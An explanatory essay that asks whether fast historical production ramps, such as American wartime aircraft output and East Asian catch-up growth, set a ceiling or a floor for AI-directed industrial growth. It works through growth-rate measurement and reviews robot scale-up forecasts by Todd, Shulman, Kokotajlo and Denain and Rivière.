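# Do historical production ramps set a ceiling on AI-directed industrial growth, or understate it?

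## What does it mean for past ramps to bound or understate AI-directed growth?

A production ramp is a sustained, rapid rise in the output of a product, an industry or a whole economy. The best-known ramps come from the Second World War and East Asia. During the war, the United States and the Soviet Union multiplied their output of tanks and aircraft within a few years. In East Asia, several poor economies grew very fast for decades by adopting techniques that richer countries already used. People who forecast AI's effects have recently used these episodes to guess how fast factories, power stations and robots could multiply under AI-directed production, in which AI systems plan, engineer and supervise while humans or robots do the physical work.

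Nobody has yet observed AI-directed production at scale, so forecasters look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases on which to base a forecast. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) chose wartime tanks, fighters and synthetic rubber, along with drones and artillery shells for the war in Ukraine. Each of these ramps followed a demand shock, a sudden and large rise in what buyers or governments will pay for a product. Denain and Rivière wrote that they could not tell whether these cases were optimistic or pessimistic for robots. Their doubt is reasonable, because the cases can be used to argue for either view.

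### Multipliers and doubling times

Two measures of speed recur in this subject. The annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's, so 2x a year means that output doubled. The doubling time is the time output takes to double at a constant growth rate. To get from one to the other:

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln (annual multiplier)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Denain and Rivière give American fighter planes a multiplier of 2.8x a year after mobilization. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and that of 2.8 is 1.030, which makes the doubling time 0.67 years, or about eight months. Before mobilization the multiplier was 1.25x, a doubling roughly every three years. An economy that grows by 10% a year has a multiplier of 1.1x and doubles in a little over seven years.

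Small differences in the annual growth multiplier can change the length of a long ramp by years. Benjamin Todd calculates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that increasing production from 10,000 humanoid robots a year to a billion would take 17 years at 2x a year. It would take about 11 years at the fighter planes' 2.8x, and five at 10x.

The phrase "times faster" needs care for the same reason. A claim that AI could make the fighter ramp five times faster might mean that the annual multiplier rises fivefold, from 2.8x to 14x, so output doubles about every three months. It might also mean that the same growth takes a fifth of the time, so output doubles about every seven weeks and the annual multiplier is about 172x. Forecasts in this field often leave the meaning unspecified, and the two readings differ by a factor of about twelve after one year.

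Percentage growth also tends to be high when output starts from very little, which is called the base effect. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers of humanoid robots produced about 16,000 in 2025 and were doubling output every six months, while makers of industrial robot arms produced about 570,000 and needed eight years to double. They regard the humanoid trend as probably anomalous, partly because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. A multiplier quoted without its starting quantity is therefore weak evidence of what a mature industry could do.

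### Why the records might be a ceiling

A ceiling is a rate that AI-directed growth is not expected to exceed. The argument for using the fastest past ramps as a ceiling is that they happened under favorable conditions. Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built for the American government, was producing a bomber an hour three years after the original request. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, attributes that speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented people in charge, and Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories. The government also wanted every aircraft. Governments could redirect entire industries by authority, which Denain and Rivière count as the unusual feature of wartime cases. A commercial expansion with fewer of these advantages ought to be slower.

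The inference holds only if better planners and more workers could not have removed the remaining obstacles. Some obstacles seem to be of this kind. Builders have to put up a factory, install precision equipment, and test the line before it produces anything. Denain and Rivière think this takes six to nine months in China, even when funding isn't a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. But they assume human builders, so their estimate doesn't show how much of the delay is physical.

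In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee takes a more pessimistic view than the ceiling argument. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a fully capable humanoid prototype and a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. His main example is a sidewalk delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but did not. He suspects that thin profit margins were part of the reason, along with engineering and maintenance. To the extent that margins were the cause, the example shows what happens when demand is weak, whereas the wartime ramps took place under strong demand. His point about repair is harder to dismiss, because robots that break down every week add little to output, however many a factory makes.

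### Why the records might be a floor

A floor is a rate that AI-directed growth is expected to at least reach. Every ramp on record relied on a limited supply of human planners and workers. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a society can build more machines but cannot manufacture more workers to run them. He also uses this limit to explain why a modern economy consumes about four-fifths of its output. Beyond a certain point, an additional factory is useless because nobody is available to staff it.

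Robots that could do most manual jobs, directed by AI systems, would change that. Factories could produce workers as well as machines, and the new workers could build more factories. The resulting acceleration of physical production, with machines making more machines without human labor, is usually called an industrial explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes human labor as the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth and predicts that this bottleneck will disappear. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise the growth rate. On this view, people reached wartime production speeds while labor, the most important input, was nearly fixed.

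AI could raise physical output before any robots arrive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), presented as a rough research note, describes an early stage in which AI systems watch human workers through wearable sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and advise each worker in real time. The systems also coordinate whole projects and reorganize firms. The note's guess is that this might raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain. That figure multiplies separate gains from better workers, better firms and more people in manual jobs, and it leaves open whether there would be enough machines and materials for all of them to work with.

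The floor argument tends to leave out the other conditions of wartime production. AI planners working for an ordinary company, which must win permits and find customers, might well build more slowly than Ford did in 1942. In the LessWrong comment thread on *How quickly could robots scale up*, a participant who expected very high profits to drive a robot boom conceded that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the Second World War. Past ramps therefore fail as a ceiling if AI-directed growth has one important new input, and as a floor if it lacks one important input they had.

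### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of these precedents often slide between three statements:

Ceiling claim: AI-directed production will not grow faster than the fastest past ramps.

Starting-estimate claim: past rates are the best first guess, and the forecaster should then adjust them for whatever has changed.

Floor claim: once very capable AI runs production, past rates are the least to expect.

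People who make the starting-estimate claim commit to the least, and can still adjust the estimate a lot in either direction. Todd starts with the wartime conversion of car plants (switching existing plants, machines and workers from one product to another) and guesses that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could make the ramp 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar adjustment in the AI 2027 scenario, from three years to one, but expresses skepticism about it. In both cases the starting estimate comes from history and the adjustment is a judgment, so a reader can accept the estimate without accepting the adjustment.

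One commenter in the LessWrong thread makes an even stronger version of the floor claim. The commenter proposes treating perhaps five times human wartime speeds as "the lower bound" if superintelligence is involved at every level of the process.

That condition matters because a good part of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasters assuming different levels of automation. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. One could consistently believe that wartime rates are close to the ceiling for their scenario and a floor for a world in which AI does all the work. The remaining dispute is over when, if ever, AI will do all the work. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could keep themselves running and growing without any human labor, whereas Lee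 gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty.

The claims also differ in what could refute them. A single ramp that exceeded the wartime rates from a comparable starting quantity would refute the ceiling claim as a general rule. No existing case can test the floor claim, because its condition has never held. Only a better reference class would justify replacing the starting estimate, and people can argue indefinitely about which class is better.

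Even the direction of a bound can depend on the reader's view of AI. Forethought's note uses biology to estimate the fastest conceivable robot doubling times. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it concludes that days or weeks are a reasonable upper bound on the speed. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion*, who thought the note underrated superintelligence, had expected it to say "lower bound" instead. The disagreement is over whether evolution got close to the limit of what is possible, much like the disagreement over how close Ford got at Willow Run.

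### A product, an industry and an economy

What a growth rate means also depends on what is growing. One product can grow very quickly by taking resources from everything else. In Denain and Rivière's parts list, for example, a humanoid robot needs six planetary reducers, which are gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for turning force. The world makes about 3 million of these a year. If robot makers bought them all, they could build 500,000 humanoids a year, about thirty times the output of 2025. Production could therefore double about five times without a new reducer plant. The next doubling would require the reducer industry to grow, and that industry would need machine tools, steel and electricity from its own suppliers.

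An industry is an intermediate case. It can still draw workers and materials from other sectors, but the larger its share of the economy, the less it can redirect. An activity that takes a thousandth of a country's output can double almost ten times before it takes up all of that output. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the United States puts about 13% of its output into structures, equipment and housing, and an activity of that size can double fewer than three times.

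The same essay models a fully automated American economy in which sectors grow at very different speeds. Machinery and primary metals double within months because the country now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities need about four years for their first doubling, or 2.4 if all equipment runs around the clock. They grow more slowly because energy is already a large part of the economy, which leaves planners less slack to redirect toward it, and because new power generation takes a lot of capital. These results assume an imagined planner and full automation from the first day, so they are not a forecast, but they show why a growth rate observed in one product cannot be used as the rate for the whole economy.

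A national economy can draw on outside resources only through imports, and the world economy has no outside resources to draw on. Otherwise, an economy can grow by putting idle people and machines to work, consuming less and investing more, or finding better methods. When American car plants switched to military production, much of the growth in tank and aircraft output came from a change in what the country made, so the wartime multipliers for those products are weak evidence of how fast the American economy as a whole could expand.

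This makes some comparisons misleading. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. That is a far bolder claim than the doubling of fighter plane production every eight months, even though it is slower, because whole economies now take decades to double. It also rests on a different kind of evidence. Binder uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate a self-reproduction rate, which is the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could grow by reinvesting all its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* makes the same kind of calculation and describes its result as a conservative lower bound for anyone who also expects rapid technical progress. That bound applies to how fast such an economy could grow if nobody consumed anything, so actual growth could fall well short of it.

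The closest historical precedent for whole economies is catch-up growth, in which a country adopts techniques already used elsewhere. Frontier expansion, in which an economy already uses the best known techniques and must invent new ones or add inputs to grow, has been much slower.

### Proposed differences between then and now

The table lists the differences that people most often propose between past ramps and AI-directed production, along with the direction of the effect that proponents expect from each, other things being equal. These effects cannot simply be added up, because a difference matters only if it affects whatever is limiting output. For example, better planning does not help a factory that is waiting for electrical transformers unless it gets them there sooner.

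| Proposed difference | Past ramps | AI-directed production | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Scarce human managers and engineers | AI systems that operators can copy | Faster |
| Robotic labor | A limited human workforce | Factories can make more workers | Faster |
| Urgency | War or national development | Profit, perhaps rivalry between states | Either way |
| Coercion | Governments could order plants to switch | Peacetime law and private owners | Slower |
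| Known designs | Products and techniques largely proven | Robots and processes still in development | Slower |
| Idle capacity | Unused American plants and workers after the Depression | Most plants and workers already busy | Slower |

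## How fast were past ramps, and how does the answer depend on what is counted?

The growth rate of even the best-documented ramp depends on what is counted. Between 1940 and 1944, American military aircraft output doubled about once a year by number of planes and about every nine months by weight. Over the same period, the American economy as a whole grew at a rate that would double output in about five years.

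### American aircraft, year by year

The aircraft figures come from *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the US Army Air Forces. It counts the planes the military accepted from factories and gives their airframe weight, which is roughly a plane's weight without its engines and equipment, plus spare parts. The figures for all munitions come from *War Production in 1944* (1945), by the War Production Board. The Board, which divided materials among American factories, valued every year's munitions at August 1943 unit costs. Real GDP, which is total output with price changes removed, comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*.

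| Year | Planes | Multiplier | Airframe weight (million lb) | Multiplier | All munitions ($ billion) | Multiplier | Real GDP multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2.8 | 24.6 | – | – | – | 1.09 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 | 8.5 | – | 1.18 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 | 31.6 | 3.7 | 1.19 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 | 56.4 | 1.8 | 1.17 |
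| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 | 61.3 | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| 1945 | 46,001 (8 months) | 0.7 | 580.3 (8 months) | 0.8 | – | – | 0.99 |

The aircraft multipliers for 1945 put eight months of output on an annual basis.

The number of planes produced grew fastest in 1941, when it more than tripled, a pace that doubles output every seven months. Their total weight doubled slightly faster, in a little over six months. By 1943 the doubling time was 14 months for the number of planes and between nine and ten months for weight, and in 1944 it was six years for the number and almost two for weight. Munitions as a whole doubled in about six months at the 1942 pace, 14 months at the 1943 pace and eight years at the 1944 pace. GDP growth peaked at a much slower rate, 18.9% in 1942, which would double the economy in four years. That is the highest annual figure since 1930 in DBnomics' *Gross domestic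 product (line 1)*.

Annual totals also hide when the ramp ended. *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces statistics, shows that monthly acceptances rose from 838 planes in December 1940 to 8,781 in December 1943. They peaked at 9,086 in March 1944 and then fell by more than a quarter before the end of the year. The annual total still rose 12% in 1944, although monthly output was mostly falling that year. The military was cutting its requirements by then, so the 1944 multiplier doesn't measure the most the factories could build.

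### From one product to a whole economy

The next table averages growth over the whole ramp, from 1940 to 1944 unless it gives other dates. The combat munitions row uses estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a wartime official at the War Production Board, reprinted in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988). Industrial production is the Federal Reserve's index of factory and mine output, which averaged 100 in 1935–39. *1940 production and trade* (2013) gives a value of 126 for December 1939, and Time magazine reported 200 for January 1943. For scale, the last three rows show about the best single year in each country's national accounts during its rapid catch-up growth.

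| What is counted | Total growth | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, by number | 263x | 4.0 | 6 months |
| Military aircraft, by weight | 45x | 2.6 | 9 months |
| Military aircraft, by value | 30x | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Military aircraft, by number | 16x | 2.0 | 12 months |
| Combat munitions | 28x | 2.3 | 10 months |
| All munitions, 1941–44 | 7.2x | 1.9 | 13 months |
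| Industrial production, December 1939 to January 1943 | 1.6x | 1.16 | 4.6 years |
| Real GDP | 1.8x | 1.15 | 4.9 years |
| Japan, peak year in the 1960s | – | about 1.13 | 5.7 years |
| South Korea, 1973 | – | about 1.15 | 5 years |
| China, 1984 | – | about 1.15 | 5 years |

Growth is generally slower on broader measures of output. But combat munitions grew faster than the number of planes, because a simple count treats a light trainer as equal to a four-engine bomber. The largest drop is between munitions, which doubled in about a year, and industrial production, which took nearly five years.

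Aircraft makers could draw on the rest of the economy, but the country as a whole had no such reserve. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944), the industry employed at most 100,000 people in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. The War Production Board's sector figures add up to a 6% rise in total civilian employment, from about 49 million in 1941 to 52 million in 1944. Over those three years, steel output rose by 8% and refined copper by about 1%, while munitions output grew sevenfold. Aluminum output grew by a factor of 2.7, but it was a much smaller industry.

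The Board also estimates that war output, measured in 1939 dollars, rose by $44 billion between 1941 and 1944 while all other output fell by $20 billion, so nearly half of the increase displaced other production. In early 1943, Time magazine reported that production experts hoped the industrial index would rise by perhaps another 10% and thought that was about the ceiling. It added that military output could still rise considerably more.

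*The Production Record* credits new production techniques, more than any other factor, with the growth in aircraft output, but its own estimates suggest that most of the growth came from adding workers. It puts the increase in manpower at perhaps sixteenfold. Output by weight rose 45-fold, so output per worker rose somewhat less than threefold. The chapter's claim is easier to defend if one credits the assembly line with making it possible for untrained people to do the work. Either way, the country as a whole could not have multiplied its workforce by 16 in four years, as the aircraft industry did.

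The East Asian peaks are a little below the best years of American wartime GDP growth. But Japan, South Korea and China kept up rates not far below their peaks for long periods, whereas the United States had three years of growth at 17% or more and then shrank by 11.6% in 1946. Some of the American growth was also recovery from the Depression, since five million people were still unemployed in 1941.

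### The effect of a small starting quantity

American factories raised their annual output by about 13,000 planes in 1941, 28,000 in 1942 and 38,000 in 1943. Over the same three years, the ratio of each year's output to the previous year's fell from 3.2 to 1.8. Whether the expansion was speeding up or slowing down therefore depends on whether we measure the planes added or the ratio. Heavy bombers show the same pattern more strongly. Their output grew about eightfold in 1942, from 313 to 2,576, an increase of about 2,300 planes. In 1943 the ratio was less than half as large, but output rose by almost 7,000.

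Tanks started from even less. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996) counts 35 American tanks built between 1918 and 1933, 309 in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943. Output therefore grew by an average of 4.6x a year from 1940 to 1943. *Industrial Mobilization*, an account of the same period, calls American wartime output impressive "when viewed in isolation" but warns about the myths surrounding it. It also says munitions production began from virtually nothing.

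When the starting quantity is small, disagreements about it can greatly change the measured growth rate. *The Production Record* gives 2,141 military planes for 1939, but Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 921. The smaller figure may leave out planes built for export. Output grew 2.8x in 1940 starting from the larger figure and 6.5x starting from the smaller one. Averaging over several years reduces the difference. From 1939 to 1944, the two figures give average growth of 2.1x and 2.5x a year, which is still a noticeable difference, but both mean that output more than doubled each year on average.

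The choice of starting month has a similar effect on slower series. The industrial production index fell from 126 in December 1939 to 111 in April 1940. Its later growth implies a doubling time of 4.6 years if measured from December, but 3.2 years, or 30% less, if measured from the April low.

### A bomber is not a trainer

Almost half the military planes that American factories delivered in 1941 were trainers. By 1944 trainers were 8%, and heavy and very heavy bombers were 17%. The average airframe, including its share of spare parts, grew from about 4,100 pounds in 1940 to 11,400 in 1944. This explains the gap between the two main aircraft series. Factories made 16 times as many planes, which were on average 2.8 times as heavy, so the total weight was 45 times as great.

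Weight is a better measure of how much manufacturing took place than a count of planes, and *The Production Record* treats it as the more accurate index. But a pound of bomber with radar and powered gun turrets takes more work to build than a pound of cargo plane, and weight misses improvements that add no weight. It also misses work done after delivery. Factories kept their assembly lines moving by building standard models, and separate modification centers made many of the changes that combat units wanted. These centers employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. A count of planes leaving the factory therefore somewhat overstates how many were ready to fight.

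Product changes can make a ramp look slower, as they did here, because each later plane took more work to build than an earlier one. They can also make a ramp look faster. If manufacturers moved from full-size humanoids to small, simple machines, counting robots would give a very high multiplier that was accurate but a poor measure of industrial capacity.

### How prices change the answer

To add planes to tanks and tents, statisticians have to value them in money, and the result depends on which prices they use. In current prices, the simplest choice, American aircraft output rose about 30 times, from $552 million in 1940 to $16.7 billion in 1944, while its weight rose 45 times. The value per pound fell by about a third as factories learned to build more cheaply, so current prices understate the growth in physical output.

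Statisticians usually avoid this by valuing every year's output at one year's prices, but the year they choose affects the growth they measure. Goods whose output grows fastest are often those whose prices fall most, since mass production makes them cheaper. Prices from an early year give these goods more weight than later prices do, so measured growth is higher. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who found it when he measured Soviet machinery output.

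Two American planes show how it works. Factories built 144 B-17 heavy bombers and 2,235 AT-6 trainers in 1941, and 5,352 B-17s and 3,298 AT-6s in 1944. The average B-17 cost $301,221 in 1939–41 and $204,370 in 1944. The AT-6 went from $29,423 to $22,952, a smaller percentage fall. The combined growth of the pair is then:

by number: 8,650 ÷ 2,379 = 3.6x

at 1939–41 prices: $1,709 million ÷ $109 million = 15.7x

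at 1944 prices: $1,169 million ÷ $81 million = 14.5x

The Gerschenkron effect explains the difference between 15.7 and 14.5, which is small compared with the error from counting the two planes as equals. The effect would be much larger if one product's price collapsed while another's held steady. It could distort a forecast that values robots at today's prices but expects those prices to fall by 90%.

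Soviet data contain an error in the other direction. The official index of wartime munitions, published in 1965, seems to have used spending at current prices. Harrison points out in *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944* that those prices fell rapidly, so the index greatly understated real growth. He rebuilt it from physical quantities, valued at Soviet prices of 1941 or 1944, and found that output rose fourfold between 1940 and the peak in 1944.

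The harder problem is that wartime prices were not market prices. The government was almost the only buyer of arms, and it negotiated contracts based on production costs. The economic historian Robert Higgs has argued that adding arms purchases to GDP at these prices makes the total close to meaningless, because the prices don't show what anyone would have given up for the goods. Civilian prices were also unreliable. Hugh Rockoff, who has studied American price controls, describes how sellers evaded them by lowering quality or selling illegally. Official price indexes missed some of these hidden price increases, so they overstated how much civilians could buy.

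Estimates of US economic growth over the same wartime years differ widely. In 1945 the War Production Board estimated that real output had grown by 22% between 1941 and 1944, which implies a doubling time of almost 11 years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis now puts the growth at 50%, which implies a doubling time of about five years. For 1939 to 1944, *Industrial Mobilization* gives 52% and the Bureau's index gives 92%.

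Part of this gap probably comes from how each source priced the arms. The Board's figures imply that the price of war output rose by roughly a fifth between 1941 and 1944, while the unit costs of most planes were falling. War spending also covered soldiers' pay and construction, where costs may well have risen, but the older estimate still looks too low as a measure of physical output. Higgs's objection applies to the newer estimate. The fact that nobody would have bought the bombers in peacetime matters a great deal to anyone who cites growth of 19% a year as a precedent for rising living standards, but less to a forecaster who wants to know how fast factories can expand. After adjusting for prices, the Board found that consumer spending fell by 2% between 1941 and 1944.

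### Ramps that people remember

Lists of famous ramps consist mostly of successes, because people seldom write about production drives that achieved little. The United States had tried to build a huge air force once before, in the First World War. In July 1917, three months after the country entered the war, Congress voted $640 million for more than 22,000 planes, intended for the campaign of 1918. By the armistice in November 1918, the army had received fewer than 12,000, most of them trainers. No combat plane of American design saw action, and the only American-built one to reach the front in quantity was the DH-4, a British design. Factories had finished a little over 3,000 DH-4s by the armistice, and fewer than 2,000 had been shipped to France.

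Yet this failed program had higher annual multipliers than the successful one of the Second World War, so a forecaster who looked only at multipliers would rank it higher. Counting planes for all customers, American output grew roughly fivefold, from about 400 in 1916 to 2,100 in 1917, and then more than sixfold, to 14,000 in 1918. The industry had started from almost nothing, and trainers were relatively easy to build.

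The later program also had failures. During the first 20 months after Pearl Harbor, according to the War Production Board, more munitions items missed their schedules than met them. Ford's Willow Run plant delivered 24 planes in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944, but the Higgins plant in New Orleans delivered only two transport planes during the whole war. A forecaster who models a new robot factory on Willow Run should also give some probability to it producing almost nothing, as the Higgins plant did.

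Targets could also be too low. In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for enough factory capacity to build 50,000 planes, which people thought far-fetched. American factories built almost twice as many in 1944. So comparing results with earlier expectations doesn't always count against the precedents, though it does show that informed people were poor judges of what was possible.

The American ramp was also extreme among the countries at war. In the estimates Harrison reprints, combat munitions output grew 28-fold in the United States between 1940 and 1944, but only about threefold in Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany. Output in those three countries grew by an average factor of about 1.3 a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

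| Country | Combat munitions, 1940 ($ billion) | 1944 ($ billion) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 42 | 2.3 |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 16 | 1.3 |
| Britain | 3.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 6 | 17 | 1.3 |

Much of the contrast is due to timing. The other three had already rearmed or begun to, and Germany in 1940 made four times as many munitions as the United States. Measured from the outbreak of war in 1939, Britain's early growth was almost as fast as America's. Harrison, in *A Volume Index Of The Total Munitions Output Of The United Kingdom*, finds that output quadrupled in the first 18 months, or about 2.5x a year, and peaked in 1944 at just over six times its initial rate. Output grew quickly from a small base, then slowed once munitions production had absorbed much of the country's industry. The Soviet average also reflects the loss of territory and factories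 to the German invasion, as well as the difficulty of expanding production.

The American multiplier is therefore a reasonable precedent for a large economy that starts with a small industry, idle workers and no fighting on its own soil. It is a poor guide to what a typical country managed, or to what the United States itself could have done from a larger base. Denain and Rivière's demand-shock cases have the same limitation.

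### A checklist for comparing rates

Anyone who sets a forecast rate beside a historical one can check the following points.

- Compare a product with a product, an industry with an industry and an economy with an economy.
- Write down the starting quantity and the total increase as well as the rate. Plane output multiplied 45 times between 1939 and 1944. In Todd's robot example, output has to multiply 100,000 times.
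- Find out what a unit is and whether it changes. If later units are larger or more complex, use weight, value or some other measure of the work involved.
- For money figures, find out which year's prices the source used, and recalculate with another year's if the data allow it. For wartime or centrally planned economies, also find out who set the prices.
- Use the same phase of growth on both sides. The fastest year of a historical ramp is comparable with the fastest year of a forecast, and monthly figures may be needed to see when each phase ended.
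- Establish why the historical growth stopped. If buyers cut their orders, as in 1944, the final rate does not show a physical limit.
- Look for slower and failed cases that began under similar conditions, including plants and programs that delivered almost nothing.
- Convert both rates into annual multipliers, or both into doubling times.

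## How have forecasts of AI-driven industry used these precedents?

Most forecasts of an AI-driven industrial boom take one lesson from the Second World War, that car factories can switch to a different product within a few years. Denain and Rivière are unusual in starting from measured growth rates. The other forecasters mostly combine the wartime example with a guess about how much faster AI could repeat it, and several rely on the same few calculations.

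### Turning car plants into robot plants

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of advanced AI, made an early version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He imagined a world with many superhuman AI systems but few robots for them to control. Robot makers were then producing hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, while the car industry produced over 60 million cars and took in more than $2 trillion. He proposed converting the car plants, which could make about a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same mass of machinery as before. He pointed out that American industry had converted to arms production over several years without superhuman intelligence to manage it.

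Shulman bases his case for speed mainly on labor and cites no wartime growth rate. He supposes that physical hand motions are perhaps 10% of the work people do now, so if AI systems supplied the knowledge through phones and headsets, a rich country could expand its manual workforce about tenfold. In his account, robots outproduce human hands in less than a year and then double in number every few months.

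Shulman supports the doubling time with an argument about cost. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the whole industrial system must double in one year, the factory has to earn most of its return in that year, which raises the capital cost of each robot roughly tenfold. Shulman expects savings on labor, larger production runs and better designs to offset this increase. If he is right, doubling that fast would be affordable, but builders might still be unable to finish the factories in time.

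Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, published a similar estimate in January 2025 in *How quickly could robots scale up*. It has three steps:

mass of cars built each year: 90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg

robots with the same total mass: 135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg = 1.7 billion

at 50% conversion efficiency: about 0.84 billion, which Todd rounds to 1 billion

Applying Todd's weights to Shulman's 60 million cars, with no allowance for inefficiency, would give 1.1 billion. The two results agree because the calculations are essentially the same. Todd told readers that little in his essay would be new to anyone who had followed Shulman.

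The arithmetic estimates how many robots the converted plants might make once they were all running, but not how long the conversion would take. Todd bases his figure of "perhaps in under five years" on the wartime example, in which car companies switched to planes and tanks in a matter of years. He asks readers who know manufacturing to tell him how feasible this is.

Mass may also be a poor guide to what a car plant could make. Much of a car's weight is in large steel parts, whereas a humanoid robot packs many motors, gears and joints into 80 kilograms. Denain and Rivière use floor space instead. They estimate that car plants make about 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot and that a humanoid plant would make about 0.09 robots. At those rates, the plants that now build 90 million cars could build about 80 million humanoids, roughly a tenth of Todd's total. The robot figure is uncertain because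 it relies on a production target for one plant, Agility Robotics' RoboFab, which currently makes a few hundred robots a year. Engineers may also learn to fit smaller machines into less space. Still, two reasonable methods give results that differ about tenfold, which is a good reason not to treat a billion robots a year as the known capacity of the car industry.

A reader of Todd's original post, also titled *How quickly could robots scale up*, thought cars were the wrong comparison. The reader argued that electric cars are simple and tolerate a lot of error, while humanoids are more like complex medical robots or the chambers used to make computer chips, which cost around $3 million each. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. The comparison with chip equipment probably goes too far. Denain and Rivière point out that even the precision gearboxes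 in robots need tolerances of micrometers, while chips need nanometers, and that gearbox makers don't need clean rooms. The reader's stronger argument is that a large car factory depends on whole regions of parts suppliers, and converting the final assembly plant doesn't convert them.

### What replaces the government's orders

Wartime manufacturers had a government that would buy everything they could make. Todd instead relies on profit as the incentive to produce, and he estimates how cheap robot labor could become.

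Todd starts with a price of about $100,000 per humanoid robot and assumes that costs fall by 20% every time production doubles. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would bring the price down to roughly $10,000. If the robot then works around the clock for three years, the hardware costs about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds $0.03. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects this to become negligible within six years as algorithms improve. He concludes that robot labor would eventually cost less than $1 an hour and perhaps less than $0.20.

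Low prices seem to require mass production, which requires customers. Under Todd's assumptions, finding customers is less of a problem because even the first robots would be fairly attractive to buyers. A $100,000 robot would cost about $4 an hour over three years, or $8 with maintenance, and the AI would bring the total to about $18, which is within the range of wages in rich countries. This result depends on robots that can truly replace workers and run almost without a break, and Todd says demand would be lower if their performance were unreliable.

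Without the car plants, Todd expects a much slower ramp, since large industries typically take decades to build. In that case, reaching a billion robots a year would take 17 years if output doubled annually. He also suggests a lower bound of 30% growth a year, which many large companies have sustained and which would take 44 years to reach the same output.

All these figures leave out help from superintelligence, which Todd guesses could make a ramp 2 to 10 times faster. If that means the same growth takes a half to a tenth of the time, the 17-year ramp would shrink to between 20 months and eight and a half years, and the five-year conversion to between six months and two and a half years. His reasons are that advanced AI could help manage factory construction and that the first robots could build more factories around the clock. Both are good reasons to expect faster growth than in the past,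 but neither explains why the range should be 2 to 10 rather than, say, 1.2 to 3.

### Tenfold growth a year

Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI 2027 project, discussed the estimate with Todd and tried to estimate the conversion's growth rate. He first imagined a world without superintelligence that treated humanoid robots as the key to winning a war. As he remembered the data, combat aircraft production had grown tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. He inferred that robot production might grow tenfold a year for a couple of years. But he then extended this rate to five years, exactly long enough to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

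Todd replied that tenfold annual growth for five years sounded like a lot and that the wartime economy hadn't quite achieved it. In fact, it fell far short of the 100,000-fold growth that Kokotajlo's extrapolation requires. The number of American military planes grew ninefold from 1939 to 1941 and 45-fold over five years, and even heavy bombers averaged only fourfold growth a year.

Kokotajlo's summary of the war implies a slower forecast than the one he drew from it. If robot output grew tenfold in one or two years and then doubled annually, it would take 14 or 15 years to reach a billion a year. Five years might still be possible if converted plants could start making robots in large numbers almost at once, as Todd's estimate supposes, but the evidence for that would be the capacity of the car plants rather than wartime growth rates.

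Kokotajlo expected superintelligence to make the process much faster. He suggested that an AI system with decades of data from car makers and robotics companies might take a week to plan how to refit existing factories to produce a million robots a year, a hundred times the 10,000 a year he started from. People would then need six months to carry out the plan. He guessed that output would reach a billion within about a year of superintelligence, and called his guesses wild.

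Kokotajlo argued that SpaceX seems to move about five times faster than Blue Origin, a rival rocket maker, even though both face the same physical bottlenecks. He added that a superintelligence should be at least as far above Elon Musk as Musk is above his typical competitors. He therefore proposed that historical human speeds, increased by perhaps 5x, should be the lower bound when superintelligence is involved at every level. Todd agreed that another 5x sounded plausible.

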